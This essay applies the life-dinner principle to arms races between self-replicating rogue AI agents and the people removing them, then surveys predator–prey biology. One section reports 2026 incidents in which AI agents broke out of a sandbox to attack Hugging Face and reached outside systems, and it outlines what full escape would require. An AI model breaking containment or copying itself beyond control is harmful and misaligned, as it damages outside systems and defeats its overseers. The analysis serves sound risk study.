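# The life-dinner principle and arms races between rogue AI and its defenders

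## What is the life-dinner principle, and why apply it to rogue AI?

The life-dinner principle is the claim in evolutionary biology that prey should face stronger pressure to adapt than their predators, and so tend to stay ahead, because a prey animal that loses a chase dies, while a predator that loses one only misses a meal. The British biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs named the principle in *Arms races between and within species* (1979) and took their illustration from Aesop. In their version, the rabbit outruns the fox because the fox is "only running for his dinner", while the rabbit is running for his life.

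The stakes seem similarly unequal when people try to delete an AI agent that runs and copies itself without permission. The agent could lose its existence, while most of the people hunting it could lose some time and money. No published work appears to apply the principle to such agents by name, so the comparison has to be developed from the biology.

### The argument of 1979

Dawkins and Krebs saw a "built in imbalance" in the penalty of failure when a fox chases a rabbit (the passage is reproduced in Wiktionary's *life-dinner principle* entry). A rabbit that fails to escape dies and will never breed again, while a fox that fails to catch it can try another rabbit.

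Dawkins and Krebs inferred from the unequal penalty that selection is unequal too. Suppose, for illustration, that a mutation lowers an animal's chance of winning a chase by one percentage point. A rabbit with the mutation loses about one percent of its expected future offspring each time a fox chases it. A fox with the equivalent mutation misses one extra meal in a hundred chases, which most foxes would survive. Such mutations might therefore last longer among foxes than among rabbits. Dawkins and Krebs acknowledged that foxes that keep failing eventually starve, but said such foxes "may get some reproduction in first" (quoted in McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, 2024, *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*).

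Unequal selection should lead to unequal adaptation. If slow rabbits disappear faster than slow foxes do, rabbits should improve faster, and over many generations the foxes should fall behind. Biologists still cite the principle to explain why so many attacks by predators fail, as McLean and colleagues note. The 1979 wording was more careful than the fable: a lineage under strong selection "may out-evolve a weakly selected one". Unequal selection is also only one factor among several. Wadhawan (2013), in a blog essay on evolutionary arms races, lists the breadth of the predator's diet as another. A predator that specialises in one prey is more likely to match each improvement in that prey than one that eats many kinds, which is in many arms races at once but may do well overall.

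### What natural selection needs

Every step of the argument after the first chase relies on natural selection, so the argument applies only where the conditions for natural selection hold. The geneticist Richard Lewontin summarized these conditions in *The Units of Selection* (1970), and Godfrey-Smith, in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), calls this summary perhaps the most commonly cited. First, the individuals in a population must differ. Second, the differences must affect how well individuals survive or how much they reproduce. Third, there must be inheritance, so that a parent that leaves many descendants tends to have offspring that do the same. While these conditions hold, the population will evolve.

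Lewontin's list does not specify genes or any other mechanism of inheritance, and he wrote that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents because of culture. Individuals also don't have to compete for anything scarce. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster.

One of his examples involves molecules rather than organisms. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, into a solution with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants, and under some conditions these copied faster than the original and took over the mixture. One variant resisted an inhibitor, a substance that slows copying. With the inhibitor present, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and the resistant variant took 2.0. Without it, both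 doubled every minute. At those rates, twenty minutes with the inhibitor would turn one ordinary molecule into about 30 and one resistant molecule into about 1,000. The resistant variant had an advantage only while something was suppressing the copies, and deletion would create roughly the same situation for a program that copies itself. However, a program can make exact duplicates of itself, and a population of exact duplicates has no variation for selection to act on.

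### Arms races, symmetric and asymmetric

In an arms race, two sides adapt in turn, and each adaptation makes a counter-adaptation worthwhile for the other side. For example, faster foxes catch the slower rabbits, which leaves the faster rabbits, and the slower foxes then go hungry. Dawkins and Krebs wrote that this can lead to runaway escalation.

Dawkins and Krebs classified arms races in two ways. A race can be between species or within one, and it can be symmetric or asymmetric. In a symmetric race both sides compete at the same task, as males do when they fight each other for mates. In an asymmetric race the tasks differ, and usually one side attacks while the other defends. Their example of an asymmetric race between species is the one between cuckoos, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and the host birds. Hosts are good at detecting cuckoo eggs but bad at detecting cuckoo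 nestlings, and Dawkins and Krebs thought the idea of an arms race might help explain why. Their example of an asymmetric race within a species is the conflict between queen and worker ants over how much to invest in different offspring. They thought symmetric races between species were unlikely to matter much, because competing species tend to diverge in their habits instead of escalating.

McLean and colleagues use "asymmetric" in another sense, to describe a race in which one species lags behind. The two senses are easy to confuse, but having different tasks does not by itself put either side behind, since a cuckoo and its host have different tasks whichever of them is winning. The life-dinner principle gives a reason to expect a lag and predicts which side will be behind.

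A contest between self-copying agents and the people removing them would be asymmetric in Dawkins and Krebs's sense, because the agents hide and copy themselves while the people search for and delete them. It might still be a Red Queen race, in which both sides keep adapting but neither gains much on the other.

### Rogue agents, copies and lineages

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as running code or sending messages. A rogue AI agent is one that keeps itself running and acts outside the control of any person entitled to direct it. A copy is one running instance of the agent. A lineage is all the copies descended from one ancestor, most naturally the first copy to escape. Defenders are the people, firms, agencies and automated systems that find and remove rogue agents or protect machines from them.

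When defenders delete a copy, its process stops and anything it had learned since it started is lost, unless the copy had saved it somewhere else. The copy's lineage loses one member, but it ends only when defenders have removed every running copy and every stored file from which something could start a new one. Rabbits have no equivalent of these stored files.

A trait that helps a copy multiply may also hurt its lineage. Lewontin describes a case in the mould *Aspergillus*, where a mutant particle multiplies inside the cell by suppressing the normal kind, but a mould left with only mutant particles dies. Selection therefore favours the mutant among particles but the normal form among moulds. By analogy, a rogue copy that replicated fast enough to attract attention might leave the most descendants for a week and then get its whole lineage removed. Nobody has observed this in AI agents.

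Much of what the press called rogue AI in 2026 fell short of this. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking into a system, breaking out of a confined one, full escape, and infiltration by an insider. In 2026, agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside organisations' systems, according to the companies' own disclosures, collected by Miner (2026) in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*. Agents have also copied themselves in controlled experiments, but as of early December 2026 nobody has reported a self-sustaining rogue population. Sourbut still counted full escape as hypothetical in October. At the end of that month, Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, reported on a warning in which Anthropic treated self-replicating AI as close but still to come.

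The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows that breaking in is very different from getting away. OpenAI was running its agents in a sandbox, a closed testing environment whose only outside connection was through an internal service for fetching software packages. The agents exploited a flaw in that service and then attacked Hugging Face. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but it did not know whose it was. Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days. It also rejects the "rogue" label, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of testing dangerous models without proper oversight.

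Whatever a court decides, the label only partly fits these agents. They acted outside anyone's effective control, but they were running in OpenAI's research environment, on OpenAI's models, and as far as public accounts show, OpenAI could end them by ending its own runs. One of Anthropic's cases is similar. In a review of 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found six in which its model Claude had reached the real systems of three organisations. In one incident, Claude wrote and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real machines within about an hour, but Claude itself did not spread.

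To escape and sustain itself, an agent would need not only a way into other systems but also hardware that its developer cannot switch off, a way to pay for or steal that hardware, and the ability to start new copies at least as fast as defenders remove old ones. Without these, there would be no lineage of copies, and so no population for deletion to act on.

### Why the principle seems to favour the rogue

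If such a lineage did exist, every copy would risk deletion each time a defender found it, while many defenders would risk very little. Sourbut puts the damage from ordinary cybercrime in the trillions of dollars a year worldwide and still calls it largely manageable. A firm that finds another intruder on a server will usually clean the server and get on with its business. By the 1979 reasoning, the rogue is like the rabbit and the firm is like a fox with plenty of other food, so the rogue should stay ahead. That result is odd, because the defenders own nearly all the machines the rogue would have to run on.

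This conclusion depends on two assumptions that may be wrong: that the rogue AI, like the rabbit, has more to lose than its pursuer, and that having more to lose makes a side adapt faster.

Deciding which side has more to lose is harder than the fable suggests. In *Frozen Evolution*, the biologist Jaroslav Flegr applies the principle to parasites and their hosts. The parasite has more to lose because defeat kills it, whereas a host that loses usually suffers only some reduction in its fitness. So the attacker isn't always the side with less at stake. An agent living on a stolen server resembles a parasite more than a rabbit, but like the rabbit, a parasite has more at stake than its opponent. However, an agent with a thousand copies elsewhere risks very little of its lineage in any one encounter, and a hospital whose systems it has shut down suffers serious harm.

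The argument that higher stakes lead to faster evolution has a weakness. The rabbit and fox example considers what each animal loses in a single chase, but not how often each faces one. A fox hunts regularly, while a given rabbit may meet a fox only now and then. McLean and colleagues accept that losing an encounter is worse for the prey than for the predator, but argue that this does not necessarily put the prey under stronger selection. They found that nobody had formally examined this inference in the 45 years since Dawkins and Krebs made it. Dawkins himself had given a reason to doubt it with the rare-enemy principle, which says that a side that seldom meets its opponent is under weak selection to resist it, however harmful each meeting is.

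## Does having more to lose make a side adapt faster?

The side with more to lose in a chase does not necessarily face stronger selection, and stronger selection does not necessarily make it adapt faster. McLean and colleagues built a mathematical model in which, as in the fable, the prey risks its life and the predator only its dinner. They found that selection can still be stronger on the predator, depending on how often the animals meet and what else is likely to kill them.

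### From a chase to a lifetime

McLean and colleagues measure fitness by expected lifespan, so an animal that lives ten percent longer leaves ten percent more offspring. If an animal's risk of dying stays constant, its average lifespan is one divided by its death rate, so a death rate of 0.2 a year gives an average lifespan of five years. We can then write down a death rate for each species and see how it changes with the capture probability *p*, the share of attacks that succeed.

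Suppose *Nx* prey share a habitat with *Ny* predators. Each predator makes *a* attacks per unit of time, each on a prey animal picked at random. Each prey animal then faces *a* × *Ny*/*Nx* attacks per unit of time, and a share *p* of them are fatal. Disease, injury and other causes kill prey at a further rate, *mx*. This gives:

prey lifespan = 1 / (mx + a p Ny/Nx)

Predators die of other causes too, at rate *my*, and they can starve. A predator catches *a* × *p* prey per unit of time, and McLean and colleagues set its starvation rate at *b* divided by that catch, where *b* is the predator's sensitivity to missed meals:

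predator lifespan = 1 / (my + b/(a p))

The "dinner" half of the fable corresponds to *b*. A fox with fat reserves and plenty of other food has a low *b* and can miss many times before it starves. No single miss kills a predator, but each additional miss does more harm than the last, because a predator that catches half as much starves at twice the rate.

Selection strength is the proportional gain in lifespan from a small improvement in *p*. For prey, an improvement is a lower *p*. The gain is the rate of attacks on each prey animal divided by its total death rate. (Formally, it is the derivative of lifespan with respect to *p*, with the sign reversed, divided by lifespan.) Multiplying top and bottom by *Nx* gives:

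selection on prey = a Ny / (mx Nx + a p Ny)

For predators, an improvement is a higher *p*, which lowers the starvation rate. The derivative of b/(a p) is −b/(a p²), so the proportional gain in lifespan is b/(a p²) divided by the predator's total death rate. Multiplying top and bottom by a p² gives:

selection on predators = b / (b p + my a p²)

The life-dinner principle requires selection on prey to exceed selection on predators. Writing that as an inequality and cross-multiplying puts the term a b p Ny on both sides, where it cancels. The rest rearranges to:

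b < (a p)² × (Ny/Nx) × (my/mx)

If predators cope well enough with missed meals, *b* is small and selection is stronger on prey, as Dawkins and Krebs expected. But how small *b* has to be depends on six other quantities, and none of them measures what an animal loses in a chase. The principle holds most easily when predators are numerous, attack often and usually succeed. It also holds more easily when other causes kill many predators, since extra food does little for an animal that will probably die of something else. It holds less easily when prey are numerous, and prey usually outnumber their predators.

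### A case where the order reverses

Suppose a predator attacks once per unit of time (*a* = 1) and succeeds half the time (*p* = 0.5). Suppose also that other causes kill both species at a rate of 1 (*mx* = *my* = 1) and that predators are fairly robust to missed meals (*b* = 0.1). With equal numbers of predators and prey, the principle requires *b* to be below 0.25, so it holds here. Selection is 0.67 on prey and 0.33 on predators, which means that cutting *p* by one percentage point lengthens a prey animal's life by about 0.67 percent, while raising *p* by one point lengthens a predator's life by about 0.33 percent.

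With ten prey for every predator, the threshold for *b* drops to 0.025 and the principle fails. Selection on predators is still 0.33, because nothing in a predator's life has changed, but selection on prey falls to 0.095. Predators are now under more than three times as much selection as prey, even though each prey animal has more to lose than before. Attacks are so rare that it can expect to live another 0.95 units of time, up from 0.67, so it loses more future life if an attack kills it.

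| Prey per predator | Share of prey deaths from predation | Selection on prey | Selection on predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 17% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.095 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.33 |

The share of deaths in the table explains the result. McLean and colleagues do not put it this way, but their formulas imply that selection on prey equals the share of prey deaths caused by predation, divided by *p*, and selection on predators equals the share of predator deaths caused by starvation, divided by the same *p*. So the life-dinner principle holds exactly when predation causes a larger share of prey deaths than starvation does of predator deaths. In the example, a sixth of predators starve. Predators kill a third of the prey when numbers are equal, so the principle holds, but only about a twentieth when there are ten prey per predator, so it fails.

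Ten prey per predator does not always make selection stronger on predators, though. With one attack per unit of time, the predators in this example make fewer than one attack in an average life, which is unrealistic for a predator such as a fox. If each instead makes 100 attacks per unit of time, and *b* is raised to 10 so that a sixth of predators still starve, selection is stronger on predators only above 250 prey per predator, compared with 2.5 before. At ten to one, predation then causes 83 percent of prey deaths, and selection is 1.67 on prey against 0.33 on predators, as the life-dinner principle predicts. Telling which side is under stronger selection therefore requires knowing what the animals die of as well as how many there are.

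Other causes of death can reverse which side is under stronger selection, even if population sizes stay the same. In the original example with equal populations, if disease and accidents kill prey at five times the rate at which they kill predators (*mx* = 5, *my* = 1), selection on prey falls to 0.18, below the 0.33 on predators. If predators have the higher rate instead (*mx* = 1, *my* = 5), selection on predators falls to 0.08, and prey stay under stronger selection until there are more than 12.5 of them per predator.

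The current success rate also matters. In the model, low success makes stronger selection on prey less likely, because hungry predators gain a great deal from catching slightly more. With equal numbers and *p* = 0.2, selection is 0.83 on prey and 1.67 on predators. Walzer, Spangl and colleagues (2026), in *Predation Under Heat Stress*, follow a common reading when they treat the fact that most predators fail in most attacks as confirming the life-dinner principle and its claim that prey are under stronger selection. Low success might result from stronger selection on prey in the past, but it is weak evidence that prey are under stronger selection now.

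### The rare-enemy principle

Dawkins had described this effect of numbers as the rare-enemy principle in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), three years after he and Krebs named the life-dinner principle. In the first version of the example, with ten prey per predator, only about one prey animal in eleven ever faces an attack, so a better escape makes no difference to the other ten. Several biologists had noticed that Dawkins's two principles have opposite effects, according to McLean and colleagues, but nobody seems to have compared them in a single model.

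An enemy's rarity weakens selection only because prey also die of other causes. Without other causes of death (*mx* = *my* = 0), every prey animal would eventually die in an attack and every predator would eventually starve. Selection would then be 1/*p* on both sides, or 2 when half of attacks succeed, whatever the ratio of prey to predators. Prey with few predators would live longer, but an animal that halved its chance of dying in each attack would still double its lifespan.

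Sensitivity to missed meals would not matter either. With *a* = 1 and *p* = 0.5, a predator with *b* = 0.1 lives five units of time on average, and one with *b* = 1 lives half a unit. Raising *p* to 0.51 lengthens both lives by 2 percent. McLean and colleagues explain that a predator that tolerates missed meals already lives a long time, so it needs a large absolute gain to do noticeably better than its rivals. No real population lives like this, but the case undermines the idea that a predator is under weak selection simply because it can survive missed meals. For selection to be weak, the predator must also be likely to die from some other cause.

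Bait collectors in Florida's Apalachicola National Forest show how a rare enemy can do well. They drive a wooden stake into the ground and rub a steel bar across it, and hundreds of large earthworms come out of the soil, some of them 12 metres away. Catania (2008), in *Worm Grunting, Fiddling, and Charming*, traced this response to moles, which eat worms but do not follow them above ground. When Catania let a mole into a box of soil containing 50 worms, about 24 on average surfaced within an hour, far more than in simulated rain. Worms have good reason to flee, since a captive mole from the forest ate about 23 of them a day, roughly its own weight.

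Herring gulls and wood turtles exploit the same response by paddling or stamping on the ground and eating the worms that emerge. When the enemy in the model is a gull, moles belong among the other causes of death in *mx*, because escaping a mole takes a different behaviour. But the worms are worse off than the model implies, because the behaviour that saves them from moles exposes them to gulls. Selection should preserve that behaviour as long as moles kill many more worms than gulls do. Catania describes a similar trick in painted redstarts, which fan their tails and flash their plumage to startle insects into flight. Flying away is a good defence against the more common birds that pick insects off leaves.

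Catania did not compare how many worms moles, gulls and turtles kill, so the evidence that gulls and turtles are the rare enemies is indirect. A simpler explanation for the bait collectors' success is that the worms may not have had time to evolve a defence, because collecting on a commercial scale took off only in the 1960s and 1970s.

### From selection to adaptation

How far selection changes the next generation depends on inheritance. The breeder's equation, which animal and plant breeders use to predict the results of their choices, links the two:

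change in the average trait = selection differential × heritability

The selection differential is the gap between a trait's average across a whole generation and its average among the members who become parents, counting each parent by its number of offspring. Heritability is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences parents can pass on. The equation thus separates "the ecology from the genetics", in a phrase from *The ‘algebra of evolution’*. The selection strength that McLean and colleagues calculate is part of the ecology. It helps determine the selection differential, along with how much the animals vary and how much that variation affects their chances in a chase. Their first model does not include heritability.

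Suppose rabbit parents are on average 2 units faster than their generation as a whole and fox parents only 1 unit faster, so the selection differential is twice as large in rabbits. If heritability is 0.1 in rabbits and 0.4 in foxes, the next generation of rabbits is 0.2 units faster and the next generation of foxes is 0.4 units faster. Rabbits improve half as much despite being under stronger selection, and would keep up only if they went through two generations for every generation of foxes.

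In the extreme case, heritability is zero. Rabbits might differ in speed only because some had better food when young. Foxes would still catch the slow ones, so the parents would be faster than average, but their offspring would be no faster than the previous generation as a whole. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* derives a selection differential above zero and a response of exactly zero for a population with no genetic variation.

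Stronger selection on prey may also leave them with less heritable variation and so slow their evolution. If only rabbits with the best genes for speed survive, most rabbits eventually have those genes and differ less from one another. Brodie and Brodie made this objection to the life-dinner principle in 1999, as McLean and colleagues report. The side with more to lose could fall behind partly because it had been under strong selection for so long.

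The breeder's equation has a mixed record outside breeding. In wild red deer, the date females give birth evolved at roughly the predicted rate, according to *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date*, although the match may be partly a coincidence. *Evolutionary stasis of a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population* describes a heritable trait that did not change even though selection appeared to favor change in one direction. The equation can also fail in controlled experiments, where selection is easier to measure. In *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics*, the line selected for small bodies did not respond at all, despite substantial and consistent selection, and simulations ruled out random genetic drift as the explanation. So even a good estimate of the strength of selection on a population may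 not predict how fast the population will evolve.

Large numbers may help prey adapt by supplying more new mutations. *Optimizing Evolution Under Cyclic Selection* (2026) models adaptation in B cells, the immune cells that make antibodies. When mutations are rare, the speed of adaptation is roughly proportional to population size, because a small population waits a long time for each useful mutation. When mutations are common, size makes little difference. In the worked example, a tenfold increase in prey numbers would cut selection on each animal by a factor of seven. If prey followed the same pattern as B cells and mutations were rare, the increase could also bring useful mutations about ten times as often. The rare-enemy principle covers only the loss of selection, and nobody appears to have combined the two effects in a model of predators and prey.

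A species with shorter generations gets more rounds of selection per year, but it does not always pull ahead in McLean and colleagues' second model, where running speeds evolve.

### What the model leaves out

Some of the model's simplifications probably make selection on predators look too weak. The model equates fitness with lifespan, so a missed meal can hurt a predator only by bringing its death closer. In many species a hungry parent also raises fewer young, so poor hunters lose offspring long before they starve. Dawkins and Krebs remark that unsuccessful foxes may breed before they die, but perhaps they breed less than successful foxes do. The model also leaves out the juvenile stage, and an animal that dies before it can breed leaves no offspring.

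Another simplification works in the opposite direction. The attack rate *a* stays the same however hungry a predator gets, whereas a real predator that misses may attack again sooner. If it could make up for every miss with no loss to itself, missing would not shorten its life, and selection would not act on its success rate at all. Prey would still be under selection to escape. McLean and colleagues acknowledge this feedback but leave it for later work.

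Population sizes are also fixed. A newborn immediately replaces each individual that dies, so better defences cannot make prey more numerous. Abrams argued in 1986 that better defences might increase prey numbers in reality, and that predators could then make up for catching a smaller share of prey by meeting more of them. This would reduce some of the pressure on predators to improve. But there would also be more prey per predator, which reduces the pressure on prey by the rare-enemy principle. It is hard to say which effect would be larger without a model of changing populations.

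In the model, a rabbit can become faster without giving up anything else. Dawkins and Krebs had considered such trade-offs but assumed that they would not change the relative strength of selection on the two sides. This seems doubtful if one side has to give up more than the other. *Defense–competition trade‐offs shape prey eco‐evolutionary dynamics across environmental gradients* models prey that can invest either in defence or in competing with each other for resources. Selection favours defence only when the trade-off is weak and resources are plentiful. When the trade-off is stronger, selection favours competitive ability. Prey in real danger from predators could therefore still evolve to compete better rather than escape better.

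Predators in the model attack prey at random, while real ones often go for the young, the old or the sick. If those animals would soon have died anyway, predation puts less selection on prey than you would expect from the number killed. Choosing prey can also create an imbalance by itself. In *Coevolutionary patterns caused by prey selection* (2018), the selective pressures on predators and prey have the same symmetrical shape, which would normally lead both sides to evolve in similar ways. But when predators choose prey according to how well their own traits match the prey's, the two sides can settle into a stable asymmetry.

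McLean and colleagues also kept the fable's assumption that a predator risks only its dinner. But dangerous prey can injure or kill a predator, and in 2020 Humphreys and Ruxton proposed the "dicey-dinner principle", which holds that predators often fail because they break off attacks that have become too risky. McLean and colleagues add that a predator usually has many more encounters in its life than any one of its prey does, so its risk adds up faster and it should accept less danger in each attack than its prey will.

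## Do prey stay ahead of predators in nature?

When biologists have measured the abilities of both predators and prey, predators have often been ahead. Prey survive most attacks, but this is weak evidence that they are ahead in an arms race. The fact that prey have more to lose rarely explains by itself which side is ahead.

Lions succeed in about 29 percent of attacks, leopards in 28 percent and grey reef sharks in 5 percent, according to figures that Walzer and colleagues collected. *The Dicey Dinner Dilemma*, by Humphreys and Ruxton, lists some even lower rates, such as 1.6 percent for a crab spider attacking bumblebees. A few predators do much better, such as diving beetles, which succeed at least 72 percent of the time. McLean and colleagues treat a capture probability of 0.5 as the point where neither side is ahead, and by that measure most prey are ahead of their predators.

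However, the success rate also depends on how much a predator loses when it fails. Pitcher plants, which trap insects in pools of fluid, catch only 1 or 2 percent of the insects that visit them. A plant loses almost nothing when an insect leaves, so it can survive with a low success rate. A predator that attacked only when it was nearly certain to succeed would have a high success rate but might still go hungry. Some defences can even raise the predator's success rate. According to McLean and colleagues, Greenwood pointed out in 1984 that predators may succeed more often against prey that gather in groups. Each animal in the group could still be safer if predators attacked it less often.

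### Lions, zebras, cheetahs and impalas

In *Biomechanics of predator–prey arms race in lion, zebra, cheetah and impala*, Wilson, Hubel and colleagues (2018) compared two predators in northern Botswana with prey they commonly chase. Collars on five cheetahs, seven impalas, nine lions and seven zebras recorded the speed and acceleration of every stride in more than 5,500 runs. The researchers also took small muscle samples from the animals' hind legs and measured how much power single fibres produced.

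| Predator's advantage in | Cheetah over impala | Lion over zebra |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle fibre power | 19% | 20% |
| Speed | 44% | 31% |
| Acceleration | 50% | 24% |
| Braking | 73% | 70% |
| Turning | 15% | 10% |

All the rows except muscle power compare near-maximum performance, which excludes the most extreme 2 percent of values. When each pair was considered separately, the difference in muscle power was statistically significant for lions and zebras but not for cheetahs and impalas.

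The predators were better athletes on every measure in the table, yet lions fail in about seven attacks out of ten. This is possible because the prey chooses when to turn or brake, and the predator has to react. No collared predator chased a collared prey animal during the fieldwork, according to *Big cats in evolutionary arms race with prey* (2018), a report by the news agency AFP, so Wilson and colleagues simulated the last two strides of a hunt. The simulated prey could accelerate in any direction in both strides, but the predator could respond only in the second. They calculated the probability of capture as the share of the prey's reachable area that the predator could also reach.

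In the simulation, prey did best by turning, and they had more ways to escape when running slowly. An impala running at top speed cannot speed up, so a cheetah can more easily predict where it will be. The real prey also came closest to matching their predators in turning.

So the predators are better athletes, but the prey survive most chases. Wilson and colleagues argue that a predator has to be the better athlete just to catch enough food. When they cut the simulated predators' acceleration below about 80 percent of its real value, the number of hunts needed per kill rose steeply. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that predators are under weak selection because a failed chase loses them only a dinner.

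Prey may also have less reason to be fast. Slower muscle fibres use less energy, which helps an animal that walks long distances to find food and water. Zebras and impalas carry a heavy load of food in their guts, whereas carnivores hunt on empty stomachs. Wilson and colleagues also note that predators hunt often, but prey are rarely hunted. A zebra with more powerful muscles would therefore use more energy every day but seldom need the extra power. This explanation combines the rare-enemy principle with the energy demands of muscle, which McLean and colleagues left out of their model.

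The rarity of hunts also affects the collar data, because a zebra that never had to run for its life while wearing a collar would look slower than it is. Wilson and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing steady strides from the comparison, but they could not rule out differences in behaviour. Muscle samples, which do not depend on how hard an animal happened to run, show a smaller gap than the collars do for speed, acceleration and braking. The true difference in athletic ability might therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

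An animal's abilities may also be left over from an old arms race. The antelope-like pronghorn of North America can run at 100 kilometres an hour, second only to the cheetah. The traditional explanation is that pronghorns evolved to escape *Miracinonyx trumani*, an extinct cheetah-like cat. If so, pronghorns may be far ahead of today's predators because the cat died out. But *Elbow-joint morphology in the North American ‘cheetah-like’ cat Miracinonyx trumani* notes recent evidence that the cat hunted many kinds of prey and could still grapple with them, which makes it less clear that it was a specialist sprinter.

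### Newts and garter snakes

The rough-skinned newt of western North America carries tetrodotoxin, the poison that makes pufferfish dangerous to eat. Some newts contain enough to kill 10 to 20 people, but common garter snakes eat them and survive. *Patterns, Process, and the Parable of the Coffeepot Incident* (Brodie, 2010) describes how Edmund Brodie and his father, who has the same name, investigated why.

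Brodie and Brodie argued in 1999 that dangerous prey can put predators under strong selection. A snake that attacks a very toxic newt may die rather than just miss a meal. If both animals are risking their lives, the life-dinner principle gives no reason to expect the prey to get ahead.

Danger alone does not produce an arms race, though. If every snake that bit a newt died, a snake with slightly more resistance would do no better than the rest, and a newt would gain nothing by poisoning a snake that had already killed it. But when the Brodies put snakes and newts together, many snakes tried to swallow a newt for up to an hour, then spat it out. These newts all walked away with no apparent injury. Only the most resistant snakes finished their meal, and those that gave up usually had trouble moving for several hours. So resistance helped a snake eat, and extra toxin probably helped a newt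 survive, although the Brodies could not yet measure the toxin in individual newts.

In *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution* (2008), Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie compared newts and the snakes that eat them at 28 places between British Columbia and southern California. They measured the toxin in 383 newts and combined this with earlier tests of 2,449 snakes, in which researchers timed each snake crawling along a track before and after injecting it with toxin. They then estimated how much eating each local newt would slow an average local snake. They counted the snakes as ahead where every newt would leave the snake with more than 85 percent of its normal speed, and the newts as ahead where every newt would leave it with less than 15 percent.

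The snakes were ahead at ten places and the newts at none. At the other 18, the two sides were close enough that differences in toxin or resistance could still affect who survived. Hanifin and colleagues pointed out that this seems to contradict the life-dinner principle, which predicts that prey should stay ahead.

However, the evidence is weaker than ten wins out of ten suggests. At six of the ten places, the newts had little or no toxin and the snakes had only the slight resistance of their ancestors, so there had probably never been an arms race. Only four places, in two regions of California, had extremely resistant snakes alongside moderately or highly toxic newts. Hanifin and colleagues infer that snakes escaped the race there only once or twice.

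Genetics may explain these escapes as well as danger does. In at least one of the four populations, a change in a single amino acid, one of the building blocks of a protein, made the snakes extremely resistant. A mutation with such a large effect could take a population from vulnerable to almost immune in very few steps. Resistance is also strongly heritable. In the litters that the Brodies first tested, almost all of the variation was genetic. Biologists know much less about how newts produce their toxin, so they cannot say whether newts could have made a similar jump.

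The snakes' diet makes their lead more surprising. Brodie found rodents, slugs, nestling birds, earthworms and frogs in the stomachs of common garter snakes, but only rarely a newt. By the life-dinner principle, a predator with so much other food should fall behind. The danger of eating newts is a plausible reason why the snakes have not, but a snake could also avoid that danger by not eating newts, and then it would be under no selection for resistance.

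*The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution is closely matched to prey* (Hague, Stokes and colleagues, 2020) tested whether newts and the snakes that eat them had adapted to each other at nine places in Washington and Oregon. It compared differences in toxin and resistance between populations with differences across the rest of their genomes, because populations can differ simply from having been separate for a long time. Snake resistance followed the local newts' toxin levels more closely than the snakes' ancestry would predict. Newt toxin levels mostly followed the newts' ancestry, and the local environment and snake resistance mattered less. The snakes therefore show clearer signs of adapting to the newts than the newts do of adapting to the snakes.

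### Cuckoos and their hosts

With cuckoos, the attacker seems to have more at stake than the defender. If the host bird throws out a cuckoo egg, the chick inside dies. If the host raises the cuckoo, it usually loses its own brood but may breed again. The life-dinner principle therefore predicts that cuckoos should be ahead. That fits the hosts' poor record at detecting cuckoo nestlings, which Dawkins and Krebs hoped to explain.

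But many hosts never meet a cuckoo, so the same prediction follows from the rare-enemy principle. Suppose cuckoos lay in 3 percent of nests and a host loses its whole brood if it accepts the egg. A host that always rejects cuckoo eggs will have only about 3 percent more offspring than one that never does. Now suppose hosts reject half of all cuckoo eggs. A cuckoo whose eggs look more like the host's, so that hosts reject only 40 percent of them, will have 20 percent more eggs accepted. So a modest improvement in mimicry benefits the cuckoo more than a perfect defence benefits the host. The defence would be worth even less if hosts sometimes threw out their own eggs by mistake.

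If cuckoos laid in half of all nests, the same perfect defence would double a host's offspring. The host would have no more to lose in each encounter than before, but selection on it would be much stronger. In the first example, stakes and numbers both favour the cuckoo, so we can't tell which of them is responsible for a cuckoo's lead. Foxes and rabbits make a better test, because there stakes and numbers usually favour opposite sides.

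It is also unclear whether the cuckoo has more to lose than its host. The chick's life depends on one nest, but its mother lays eggs in many, and her body produces the shell that has to fool the host. If the mother's loss is what counts, she risks one egg out of many, while the host risks a whole brood.

Hosts can respond even though they may have less at stake. McLean and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which Robert and Sorci reported a rapid increase in defences among village weavers in a part of Hispaniola that brood parasites had recently reached. They also cite a 2003 study in which Langmore, Hunt and Kilner described hosts that reject the parasite's young. Poor detection of nestlings is therefore not inevitable for all hosts.

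### Predators that give up

Humphreys and Ruxton explain low hunting success without assuming that predators have fallen behind in an arms race. They imagine a chase that reaches a fork, where one path is safe and the other is risky for both animals, perhaps because of loose ground or a strong current. The prey chooses a path, and the predator then decides whether to follow. On the risky path, the predator should follow only if:

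B × (Ca + Cp − Ca × Cp) > Q

Here *B* is the value of the meal and *Q* is the predator's loss from taking the risk. *Ca* is the chance that the path itself kills the prey, and *Cp* is the chance that the predator catches it there. The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one of these happens. This is the chance that a predator that follows gets a meal, since the model assumes it eats the prey either way.

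Suppose the prey has a 40 percent chance of dying on the safe path. On the risky path, the ground has a 10 percent chance of killing it and a pursuing predator has a 30 percent chance of catching it, for a combined risk of 37 percent. If the risk to the predator is as bad as losing half a meal, the predator should give up, because 0.37 is less than 0.5. The prey then cuts its risk of death from 40 percent to 10 percent by taking the risky path. If the risk to the predator is only as bad as losing a fifth of a meal, the predator should follow, and the prey's risk falls only to 37 percent.

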